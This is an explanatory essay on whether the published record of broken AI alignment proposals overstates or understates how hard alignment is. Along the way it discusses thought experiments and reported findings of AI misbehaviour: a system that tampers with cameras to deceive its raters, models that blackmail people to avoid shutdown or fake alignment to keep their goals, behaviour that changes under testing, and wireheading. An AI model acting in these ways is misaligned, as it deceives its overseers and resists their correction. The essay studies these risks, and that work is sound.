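# Selection effects in the public record of broken alignment proposals

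## How alignment proposals are made, broken and recorded

The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Designers must choose a goal that a very capable system could follow to the letter without doing harm (outer alignment), and they must get the training process to instil that goal, or any particular goal (inner alignment). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, treats inner alignment as the more basic difficulty in its introduction, *The Problem* (2025). Current training shapes behaviour that developers can observe, but gives them no way to check the goals behind it.

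An alignment proposal is a stated method for making an AI system do what its designers intend. It may be a theoretical scheme that nobody has built or a training technique that researchers have already tried. Researchers keep publishing proposals, and others keep publishing reasons why they fail. The public record consists of the proposals and verdicts that an outsider can find in papers, posts and reports. Some people conclude from it that alignment is very hard. Whether the record supports that conclusion depends on how proposals and verdicts get into it.

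### Breaking a proposal on paper or by experiment

A break is an argument or experiment showing that a proposal fails to meet the standard it was meant to meet. Arguments usually use a counterexample, a real or hypothetical case in which the proposal would produce a bad result. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a simple one in *My research methodology* (2021). Suppose a system predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan with the best ratings. If the system understands the world better than its raters do, it could find a plan that tampers with the cameras so that they show false footage the raters like. That plan would get the top rating. Christiano does not know whether or when this would happen, but he rejects the proposal because nothing he knows rules it out.

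Christiano's research consists largely of proposing an algorithm and then looking for a story about how it fails. ARC later presented this as a dialogue between a Builder, who proposes and revises algorithms, and a Breaker, who looks for counterexamples, which gave the builder-breaker method its name. A proposal fails if the Breaker can tell any plausible story, even a quite exotic one, in which the resulting system is either badly misaligned or unable to compete with unaligned rivals. Christiano expects to spend much of his time believing that all his current candidates would fail in the worst case, but he put the chance of eventually finding one that survives at 25 to 50%.

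People who try to break proposals also make mistakes. Christiano challenged imitative generalization, a scheme in which the AI's model of the world has to be one that people can understand, with a story about an AI that simulates the world at the level of atoms. The story turned out to contradict itself, since a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that same computer. He then found a less extreme version that he thought probably could happen, and went back to improving the scheme.

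Experiments break proposals differently. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), set AI agents to invent training methods against ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (caving to whatever the user believes). They also tested 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on seven of those failures. For each benchmark they computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

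(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and the optimum is a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. Because this mean multiplies its terms, a method that leaves one benchmark unchanged scores zero even if it improves the others. They also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

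Those ideas broke by the experiment's standard, but some may well have been partial successes, meaning they reduced a problem or solved it only under some conditions. The two standards also have little to do with each other. For all ten failures, the agents' best methods beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. None of these methods solves the problem in the camera story, and nobody proposed them for that purpose.

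### From broken proposals to a hard problem

The inference at issue runs as follows.

1. Researchers have made many proposals for aligning advanced AI.
2. Every proposal that somebody examined closely turned out to break.
3. If alignment were easy, some of the examined proposals would probably have survived.
4. So alignment is probably hard.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, states premise 2 at full strength in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he writes that he can instantly point to gaping holes in every candidate plan. He adds that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down, a property known as corrigibility. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says more briefly that no hope has both persuaded widely and "stood up to skeptical examination". The forum post *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* makes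 a more modest claim, limited to the alignment plans its author has heard, whose failure is part of the reason for his pessimism.

When Yudkowsky calls alignment hard, he means that people will not manage it in time and on the first attempt that matters. He expects that they would manage it given a century and unlimited retries. Most of *AGI Ruin* consists of arguments that whole classes of proposal must fail, and he bases his claim that alignment is hard mainly on these rather than on the tally of broken proposals.

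Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts much of premise 2, since he thinks no current plan has a particularly high chance of working without a lot of iteration, but he disputes premise 3. He argues that society has spent very little total effort on alignment, and that MIRI working alone would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve, so its failure with corrigibility is not much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. He made a similar point in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, where he said that many technical problems feel intractable and are then solved after ten years of work.

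Premise 3 is also weak because it works only if the examined proposals resemble the rest of what people have tried. That weakness would remain even if the effort had been enormous.

Someone who judges her colleagues' baking by the cakes they bring to the office sees better cakes than they usually bake, because they leave the sunken ones at home. Their choice of which cakes to bring is a filter, a step at which some attempts drop out of view for reasons related to how they turned out or who made them. The difference this filter makes to her opinion of their baking is a selection effect. The sunken cakes are like the file drawer, which in research means the results, mostly null or negative, that researchers don't publish.

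Most scientific fields publish their successes more readily than their failures. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites Fanelli, who in 2010 documented rising rates of positive results across disciplines. The literature on theoretical alignment schemes, by contrast, consists largely of failed proposals. Either nearly all such proposals fail, or a different selection effect determines which ones are published.

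### Six steps from an idea to the record

Attempts drop out at every stage before an outsider can count them. Someone has to conceive an attempt, try it in private and announce it. Then other people have to examine it, write down a verdict and remember that verdict.

Most possible attempts are never started. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC thought it had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies. The attempts people think of also depend on which problems appeal to them. Yudkowsky complains that almost everyone in the field picks problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish. Christiano, who disagrees with him about a great deal, also thinks that researchers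 gravitate to tractable work and are not too picky about what it helps with. An attempt on the hardest part of the problem may therefore be missing from the record because nobody wanted to work on it.

Private trials remove far more proposals from the public record. Chen and colleagues, for example, scored roughly 150 methods and used the best one in their headline comparison with human researchers. They point out that this biases the result upwards, because the top score in a large and noisy field is partly luck. They at least plot the other methods' scores, and their agents had to write up each method before seeing its result. A lone researcher who tries eight things and posts the ninth leaves no such record. A theorist can likewise reject an idea in an afternoon without telling anyone.

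Whether an author announces a proposal depends on what there is to gain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 and received 197 proposals in January and February. At a high level, most of them explored approaches that ARC had already considered. Probably few of them would have reached the public without the money and the invitation. AI companies, by contrast, might have better plans than they publish. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that the companies are secretly competent in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the companies to banks that still impose discredited password rules. The comparison shows that rich institutions can be incompetent, but not what plans any particular company has left unpublished.

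Contest entrants can at least hope that someone will read their proposals, but other authors often cannot. In a pilot study, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny, one person did the coding, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 27.8%. The study also counts only what each paper cites, so it would miss a rebuttal published a year later. Even so, it would be surprising if close outside examination were routine.

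Examiners also choose which proposals to examine. Christiano complains that *AGI Ruin* does not engage with the most serious hopes for solving the problem, and that Yudkowsky tends to object to one implementation of an idea when later researchers could pick another. A proposal that nobody examines counts as neither broken nor surviving. Premise 2 could therefore be true only of a small set of easy targets.

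A verdict on a proposal enters the public record only if someone writes it down. *Reproducibility* (2025) gives the usual reasons why AI researchers seldom publish negative results: journals reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, and few people cite them. In alignment, even strong opinions go unpublished. One reader of *AGI Ruin* privately wrote a list of his disagreements and described it publicly only after Christiano had posted a similar one. Another commenter then asked whether people had been waiting for Christiano to go first. Researchers who doubt particular research directions hold back as well, and a third commenter under the same post wished they were more open about their doubts.

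An entry that won an ELK prize could still be remembered as a broken proposal. To win, an entrant generally needed a strategy that beat every counterexample on ARC's list, so that the Breaker would have to think of a new one. After awarding 32 prizes, ARC published a write-up that organised the main families of proposals by the counterexamples to them. Readers who look up the proposals years later find this write-up, where winning entries can appear as broken.

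Readers also remember counterexamples as stronger than they were. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, warns in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) that somebody could read the literature and conclude that researchers confidently expect AI systems to seize control of their own reward signals, when the actual claim is that training by reward cannot rule this out. ARC likewise said that its own counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". In the wider sciences, readers often forget the evidence against a proposal instead. *Dead Science Walking* reports that retracted papers often go on collecting positive citations, and that automated literature summaries can leave out negative findings.

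### Four suspected filters

Someone who distrusts the record of broken proposals can point to four filters in particular.

- Critics write up vivid breaks. This filter acts when examiners decide which verdicts are worth writing, and again in memory, where an AI that fakes its own camera feed has a large advantage over a method that made a model somewhat less sycophantic.
- Quiet partial successes go unpublished. Some authors never announce them, and some examiners see nothing in them to write about.
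- Insiders rebut outsiders' naive proposals in public. This acts at the announcement and examination steps. One ELK entrant posted a couple of self-described "hand-wavy" stubs under *Prizes for ELK proposals* after ARC had indicated that existing counterexamples were meant to cover them, so that ARC could explain why in the open.
- Authors refine strong proposals before they announce them. This belongs to the private step, and it means that a good idea may be out of sight for the whole period in which weaker ones are collecting counterexamples.

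These selection effects may not all bias the record in the same direction. Attention to vivid breaks, the omission of partial successes and public rebuttals of beginners would each make alignment look harder than it is. Private refinement can bias the record either way. It keeps a promising proposal out of the record while the author is still working on it, which also makes alignment look harder than it is. Once the author announces the proposal, success looks easier than it was because the discarded drafts are missing.

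The file drawer problem, in which null results go unpublished, also distorts the count of broken proposals. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes leaving failures unpublished as rational when finding someone else's failure took more effort than repeating it. A team whose training technique had no effect has little reason to report it, so the published techniques look better than the average attempt. The record may therefore be too pessimistic about theoretical schemes, where a clever break earns its author credit, and too optimistic about training techniques, where a null result earns very little.

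## The view that the record makes alignment look harder than it is

Someone can accept that every examined proposal failed and still think the record makes alignment look harder than it is. They can argue that too few people have tried to solve the problem, and that critics attacked early versions that someone could have improved.

### Christiano's objections

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano discounts MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility because MIRI would probably have failed whether or not one exists. Suppose, for illustration, that a formula is as likely to exist as not, and that a small group has a 5% chance of finding it if it exists. The group's failure is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely if there is no formula as if there is one. This likelihood ratio raises the chance that no formula exists from 50% to only 51%. If a large and capable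 field with an 80% chance of success had failed instead, the ratio would be 1/0.2, or 5, and the chance would rise to 83%. Christiano gives no such percentage for MIRI, and his argument depends on whether his low estimate of what MIRI could do is right.

Christiano objects to attacks on single implementations because a research project succeeds if at least one way of carrying it out works. He argues that a critic therefore has to address the strongest existing version, and then ask whether the criticism will still hold once people have learned more. He complains that Yudkowsky applies this standard unevenly, allowing for methods nobody has thought of yet when he considers how a future AI might cause trouble, but being much less generous about what future researchers might think of.

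Yudkowsky (2006) had made much the same point himself, in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He warned readers not to declare it impossible to build a friendly AI, because that claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, and a single success would refute it. He thought it more likely that the problem is solvable but nobody will solve it in time. The two men therefore agree on the logic but disagree about how likely researchers are to find a method before they need it. A tally of past failures helps answer that question only if past effort resembles future effort.

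Christiano thinks people mostly don't know how hard alignment is. He thinks it may well be very hard, and that people may fail even if it is easy. He also concedes to the pessimists that researchers in other fields often pick problems that are just barely out of reach, whereas people took up alignment because it is important, and nobody made sure that it was solvable.

### Hibbard's happy machines and Yudkowsky's smiley faces

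Bill Hibbard published one of the early alignment proposals in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He rejected rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because he thought rules are always ambiguous and didn't want a superintelligent machine looking for loopholes in them. He wanted to give machines values instead. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour had led to it.

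He added some precautions. The machines should also learn to predict future happiness, and they should have no values in their own interest. Nobody should reduce their values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky used this proposal in his 2006 chapter as an example of technical failure, meaning an AI that doesn't work the way its builders think it does. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, quotes the passage. Yudkowsky asks whether a network trained in this way would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human. If it did, and if it were superintelligent, would it tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces? He compared the proposal to a story about a US Army neural network that seemed to have learned to spot camouflaged tanks. It had actually learned to tell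 cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks all came from cloudy days. (Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never found an original source for the story.)

Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, objected that he had never proposed the army's kind of neural network. He was right, since his column mentions neural networks only in passing, as one kind of learning machine that researchers were working on. He also told Yudkowsky not to assume an implementation so poor that it missed distinctions trivial to any human. By then he had already replaced the idea. In his 2004 version, one learning process keeps updating its picture of what human happiness looks like, and people's agreement reinforces it. A second process learns how to behave, and is reinforced by happiness as the first process recognises it. That design resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),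 the partly successful method companies now use to train chatbots.

The argument about poor implementations was over whether a machine that can tell two things apart would also classify them as people do. In a second exchange under the same title, ten days later, Yudkowsky agreed that any superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smiling human, but he doubted that it would count only the human as a good example. Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was the better wording. He replied that people agree overwhelmingly about what a human is, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn their classification.

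Yudkowsky set out his side more fully in *Magical Categories* (2008). Suppose a machine is trained on smiles, frowns, cats, boats and cars, and later comes across molecular smiley faces. A classifier that counts these as smiles and one that doesn't can both fit the training data perfectly. Which one the machine adopts depends on how it generalises, and more intelligence does not make it generalise as its builders would wish. He also argued that even a machine with a flawless concept of a human smile could get the most smiles by wiring people's faces into permanent ones. The accurate recognition Hibbard pointed to would not prevent this.

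Yudkowsky was less careful about which version he attacked. Hibbard asked him to quote the 2004 paper, because he now rejected the hard-wiring in the 2001 passage. Yudkowsky refused because he saw no relevant difference between the two proposals and thought no paragraph in the later paper would make as much sense to an outside reader. He offered a footnote instead. Hibbard answered that if the versions didn't differ, criticising the later one would be fairer and would demonstrate the argument better. Yudkowsky returned to the 2004 version at the end of *Magical Categories*, but only for a few lines. He wrote that the AI would mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

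The essay also makes Hibbard look more careless than he was. Yudkowsky's quotation stops just before the sentences about predicting future happiness and omits the warning about averages in the next paragraph. Yudkowsky calls the source a peer-reviewed journal to show that he isn't attacking a straw man, but Hibbard describes the piece as a column summarising a book draft. The missing sentences would not have fixed the proposal, though, because a machine that predicts future happiness still needs some way to recognise it, and Hibbard wanted to teach the machine to do this with the same training.

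### The revision of 2012

Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that the proposal was broken because the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument and called it moot. But the fault he admitted is close to the one in Yudkowsky's second argument, where the machine changes people's faces because that is easier than pleasing them.

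He presented a replacement the same year, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. It uses two AI systems, one after the other. The first only learns. It looks for the program that best explains everything it has observed, with a preference for short programs, and that program includes a model of what each person values. Separate AI systems of roughly human ability talk to people on its behalf, so it never has to act in the world. The second system does act, and it scores each possible future z as follows:

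U(z) = (1/N) × Σ f(u_d(z))

The sum runs over the N people on a list that the designers compile when they start the second system. For each person d, u_d(z) is a rating between 0 and 1. The system gets this rating by having its model of the person as they are now explore a simulation of the future z and then rate it. The function f rises more and more slowly, so the system gains most by helping the people whose ratings are lowest.

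The repaired design counts only the ratings of people on a fixed list, as they are now. If it used the ratings of people as they will be in the future, the system could raise its score by changing them into people who are easier to please. The fixed list removes the incentive to create new people with easily satisfied wishes. If the models of people are accurate, the design also avoids the outcome in the smiley-face story, because hardly anyone who toured a galaxy of smiley faces would rate it highly.

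Hibbard proved only that the first system reports its model accurately and takes no other action. He had no proof that the second avoids all unintended behaviour, and he left open whether it should update its picture of people's values as those values change. A Breaker could probably adapt Christiano's camera story to this design. The ratings depend on a short simulated tour, so a future might look fine there but be terrible in places the tour doesn't reach.

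Other researchers did examine part of this later work. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) argued that an agent won't doctor its own observations to get a high score if its goals refer to its model of the world. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) gave an example in which an agent with goals of roughly this kind deludes itself anyway. Hibbard told them privately that his utility functions were different in spirit from theirs, and they reported his objection in a footnote.

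### The version people remember

The 2012 paper won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best safety paper at its conference. The institute, since renamed MIRI, evidently didn't dismiss Hibbard even though its co-founder had made an example of him, because Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, lists MIRI as one of his two affiliations. But Hibbard writes in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019) that people have largely forgotten the 2012 paper. He took some comfort from the AI researcher Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which he thought contained very similar ideas.

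The smiley-face example has lasted much better. A copy of *Magical Categories* with its comments lists about 60 later posts and comments that link to the essay, the latest from 2025. These links show which document people find, though not whether they accept Yudkowsky's account of Hibbard. MIRI's 2014 introduction, *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, also discusses training an AI on camera images of smiling humans, but leaves out the later revisions. One early commenter agreed with Yudkowsky's general point but called the smiley faces one of the stupidest illustrations he could have chosen, and suggested an AI that puts a contentment drug in the water supply instead. Another early reader, the AI researcher Shane Legg, thought maximising happy faces was clearly too shallow a goal, and added that he would have to read more of Hibbard to understand his position.

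Yudkowsky kept the old version partly because outsiders could follow it more easily, and readers then remembered that version, which is a clear case of a filter. Correcting for the filter helps the optimist less than she might hope, because it doesn't add a success to the record. Readers who go by memory count one proposal and one break. The originals contain a proposal that its own author gave up as broken, and a successor that faces an objection to one of its foundations and has had no full verdict. The correction therefore adds an undecided case and changes the reason given for the first failure.

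The exchange also shows why a record can look worse than the research behind it. Yudkowsky said that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI*, his early work, that he would still call correct, although some of its criticisms of other methods held up. He remarked that it is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right. After a critic refuted Hibbard's column with a single image, Hibbard took eleven years to produce a version that he was willing to defend against that criticism.

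### Problems that stayed unsolved for decades

Optimists can point to mathematics, where longer runs of failure have ended in success. The permanent of a square table of numbers is closely related to the determinant. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to compute determinants of large tables, but nobody has found a fast way to compute permanents. Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, is that no fast method exists that uses only addition and multiplication, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains.

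For more than forty years, nobody could prove that computing the permanent of an m-by-m table takes more than roughly m² × log m operations, a far weaker statement than Valiant's conjecture. Then, on November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a 70-page proof of the conjecture by its model Claude. OpenAI published a proof by a different route within four hours, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anyone judging the problem by its record that October would have seen only 47 years of failure.

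The episode supports the optimist less clearly than it first appears to. People had long failed to prove that the permanent has no fast method of this kind, which wrongly suggested that a proof was impossible. They had also long failed to find such a method, and the proof showed that there was none to find. The search for an alignment method resembles that second effort, in which the long run of failures was a good guide.

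A result from October 2026 is therefore a better comparison. The exponential time hypothesis held that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Researchers believed it largely because decades of work had produced no faster method. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, as Aaronson mentions in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), so faster methods exist despite the long failure to find one.

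Such examples are also subject to a selection effect, because a famous problem makes news when somebody solves it and not when it goes unsolved for another year. P versus NP, the more famous relative of Valiant's conjecture, is still open. The examples show that a long run of failures can end, but they don't show how often this happens.

Mathematicians can check a proof when it arrives, which is a more important difference from alignment than the length of the run. Anthropic's proof came with 73,000 lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. 凤凰网 points out that people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove. For Valiant's conjecture, that means reading some definitions carefully, but in alignment, saying exactly what the designers want is a large part of the problem, and no program can check the result against their intentions.

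An alignment method can also pass every available test and still be wrong. *Magical Categories* describes a machine that values smiles. It appears to work while it is weak, because it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but it behaves differently once it has the power to produce them by other means. Researchers who tested it while it was weak would have recorded a success.

Christiano thinks that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field, and that researchers can learn a lot from experiments before anything irreversible happens. For example, they can build small models of alignment failures and see which methods prevent them. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He also expects that companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, and so won't have to solve it until it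 is too late.

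## The view that the record makes alignment look easier than it is

Pessimists expect the same gaps in the record to contain failures. They think researchers drop most of their bad ideas without telling anyone, and that many proposals remain unbroken only because nobody competent has tried to break them. Some also expect methods that work today to fail on more capable systems. If they are right, even readers who find the record discouraging underestimate how hard alignment is.

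### Failures that nobody described

The best example is MIRI's research. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for alignable AI that didn't rely on the training methods behind today's neural networks. It kept most of this work private under a non-disclosure policy. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it their main focus. A colleague later said that both men felt their past alignment research had failed.

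Outsiders know that the project failed but know very little about what the team tried. The update sums up the project's aims in three phrases and describes no method or counterexample. MIRI also warned that its published work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the project badly, the domain was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. He had lost hope in the project partly because the work was going too slowly for a field with a deadline, but he still had some hope for the theory. The project was abandoned rather than broken, since nobody showed that the approach could not work.

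Later accounts add little. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, a reader asked for a list of what MIRI had produced. An employee, Duncan Sabien, replied that, in his opinion, a research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but "resulted in (essentially) nothing". It is unclear from his reply whether this was the end of the 2017 project or something separate. Sabien also said that MIRI publishes no complete list mainly because it wants to be free to try odd things without justifying each one, rather than for secrecy.

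The forum post *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that outsiders cannot learn from MIRI's mistakes because MIRI has published no post-mortems, apart from some corrigibility papers that Yudkowsky has labelled as failed. Its author also suspects that people hold back strange ideas because they imagine that MIRI has already tried them in secret. If so, undocumented failures also reduce the number of new attempts.

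AI companies sometimes mention failures only in passing. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gives one short paragraph of *Alignment is not solved* (2026) to his colleagues' work on overseeing "hard fuzzy tasks", where it is difficult to say what counts as a good answer. He writes that they spent much of 2025 on this, made little progress and don't really know why.

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave another example in a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of training models on more alignment research so that the models could help with that research. Opinion has since roughly reversed, because such texts might teach a model to play a malicious AI or show it which safeguards to evade. Shah brought this up to explain why companies should avoid binding commitments, so anyone compiling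 a list of failed proposals could easily miss it.

These cases show that the record undercounts failures, but the missing failures don't necessarily make alignment look much harder. Researchers who eventually solve a problem also discard many drafts, and an organisation that keeps its research private by default hides its successes too. Hidden failures are evidence of difficulty only if there are more than a solvable problem would produce, and nobody has counted them in alignment or worked out how many to expect.

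### Unbroken and unexamined proposals

A proposal may be unbroken because capable critics attacked it and found nothing, or because no capable critic has looked at it. Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal in ten is sound, and that critics find the flaw in 80% of the unsound proposals they examine and never condemn a sound one. If they examine every proposal, then 36% of the unbroken ones are sound:

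0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36

If they examine only a fifth of the proposals, chosen at random, the share drops to 12%, barely above the initial 10%. When few proposals are examined, the fact that one remains unbroken is only weak evidence that it is sound.

Yudkowsky thinks capable critics are extremely scarce. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that he worked out its arguments without anyone prompting him, and that he doesn't know how to teach others to do this. He thinks the ability is probably related to "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail. He takes it as a bad sign that after twenty-one years in the field he was still the one writing these arguments down. He allows that others may have known the same things and been unable to write them up clearly, but he isn't hopeful that this is so. He wants researchers to look for flaws in their own plans, and complains that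 they treat this as somebody else's job.

MIRI tried a rough test of this in December 2022, after OpenAI had published a plan to use AI to help align AI. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI passed on Yudkowsky's request that readers write down their own criticisms of the plan before MIRI published any, and mark whatever they had heard from MIRI people. Soares called it a chance for readers to show that they would have seen the problems themselves.

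One respondent spent about two hours listing objections and then sorted them by origin. Three were the respondent's own, three came more or less directly from MIRI, and seven were of unclear origin. The respondent guessed that two or three of those seven might have occurred to them without MIRI. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied with links to three posts he had already written, which together covered the main parts of the plan. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* was its author's first attempt at such a critique and took about a week. *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.* compared the plan with a management checklist and concluded that people should expect the plan to fail.

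People who can find flaws therefore seem less rare than Yudkowsky suggests, at least once somebody gives them a plan to criticize. Most of the replies were prompted by the challenge, so they aren't evidence of what people would have noticed without it. Wentworth's posts are better evidence because he wrote them before the challenge. But the plan came from one of the world's leading AI companies, and an unknown author's proposal probably wouldn't get even one critique that took a week.

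Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated Yudkowsky's arguments in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Most rejected his point about finding flaws unprompted, because they didn't think a researcher had to come up with every argument alone to make progress. They were split on his complaint that the field isn't working on the real problems. They had an interest in rejecting criticism of their own field, but they agreed with several of his technical objections, including his claim that corrigibility conflicts with how goal-directed systems reason. They could evidently recognise a serious flaw when somebody pointed it out, which is easier than finding one.

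A shortage of critics doesn't justify counting unexamined proposals as failures. In the example above, each unexamined proposal still has its original one-in-ten chance of being sound. A pessimist who puts the chance much lower is assuming that alignment is hard, which is the conclusion the record was supposed to support. And if critics prefer proposals that are easy to break, the ones they skip may be better than average.

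### Rewards for visible success

Yudkowsky complains that researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. He adds in *AGI Ruin* that the field could not recognise real progress, so a billion dollars of extra funding would produce mostly noise. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, says he is pessimistic largely because almost nobody works on the most central technical challenges, not because he thinks alignment is extraordinarily difficult technically. MIRI (2024) likewise described most of the field as working on problems adjacent to the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, written when OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven people, made a similar complaint about the world's roughly 300 alignment researchers. If these critics are right, many published successes provide little information about the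 hardest part of the problem.

The published failures are then weak evidence about the core problem too. One reader replied to MIRI's 2024 update that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original lines of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and that their failure wasn't overwhelming evidence of doom. Christiano makes a similar objection, that society has put very little effort into the problem. A pessimist can't argue both that hardly anyone has worked on the core problem and that the record shows how hard it is.

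Companies can also hide problems from themselves by rewarding the appearance of success. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard shows fewer errors. He thinks RLHF has the same effect on AI systems, because human raters reward answers that look good. Training then fixes some problems and makes others harder to see. A company that keeps training until it sees no more problems may sincerely believe it has solved them.

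In 2025, Anthropic's researchers had one AI try to make a model misbehave and another judge the transcripts. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available, and by this measure the company's models improved a great deal between May and November. The rate of agentic misalignment, which includes blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, fell to essentially zero after the researchers added some simple training aimed at it. A real cure and Wentworth's dashboard would both produce that drop, so it is hard to tell which one explains it.

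The improvement could have been false if the model behaved well only because it recognised tests. To check this, the researchers removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more alert to being tested. The finished model recognised tests much less often and was also much less misaligned, whereas its behaviour should have got worse if it had been behaving well only for the testers. This is only modest evidence against the dashboard explanation, because other changes during training may have contributed.

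Incentives can favour reports of failure too. Soares told donors in 2020 that MIRI's main project had largely failed, which was not in its financial interest. MIRI has since moved from technical research to warning the public, and in its 2025 appeal it sought $6 million for its work. It now has more to lose if alignment turns out to be easy. A commenter on its 2024 update had already warned that even apparent progress on alignment could badly damage its credibility.

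People who are very optimistic or very pessimistic about alignment also leave technical work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he expected current strategies to be enough, while Yudkowsky and Soares had turned to other work after losing hope in their own research. The people who stay and write the record are more likely to think that alignment still needs their work and that the work might succeed.

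### Breaks that may come later

Some methods may work while a system is weak and fail once it is stronger, as with the machine that values smiles in *Magical Categories*, so their failures aren't in the record yet. *AGI Ruin* argues that some problems don't appear in weaker systems, while others return after a first patch. An AI can't hide its aims from its developers until it is clever enough, and it won't seriously consider overpowering them until it could succeed. Yudkowsky guesses that deception appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, so around half of a superintelligence's problems would first appear after it has started deceiving people.

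Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, gives a detailed recent version of the argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks that current models are pretty well aligned but that developers have met only the easy versions of the problems. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was bad, and the misaligned models found so far have written out their bad intentions in their visible reasoning. He worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, because gaining resources and influence helps with almost any such task. An AI trained this way might pretend to share its developers' goals so that they won't change its own. When he wrote, developers had done little training of this kind.

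Leike, who is more optimistic, agreed in January 2026 that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman. He expects that many current methods will no longer work the same way once researchers can't understand what models are doing on many tasks.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The charge of unfalsifiability is partly fair here, because no success today can refute a prediction about systems that don't exist yet. A pessimist who discounts every success in advance can't learn from any of them. But it is still reasonable to give present breaks more weight than present successes, because a method that fails on a weak system will probably fail on a strong one, while a method that works on a weak system might not work on a strong one.

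Predictions could test the argument one part at a time. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem arising from pretraining alone, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, at 5 to 10%. He has since lowered it to 1 to 5%, because much larger models still behaved at that stage as predictors rather than agents with their own goals. He put the chance from long-horizon training at 20 to 25%, and that estimate should also change once companies do much more of it. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* thinks researchers already have evidence about the hard parts, since intelligence in today's models doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation.

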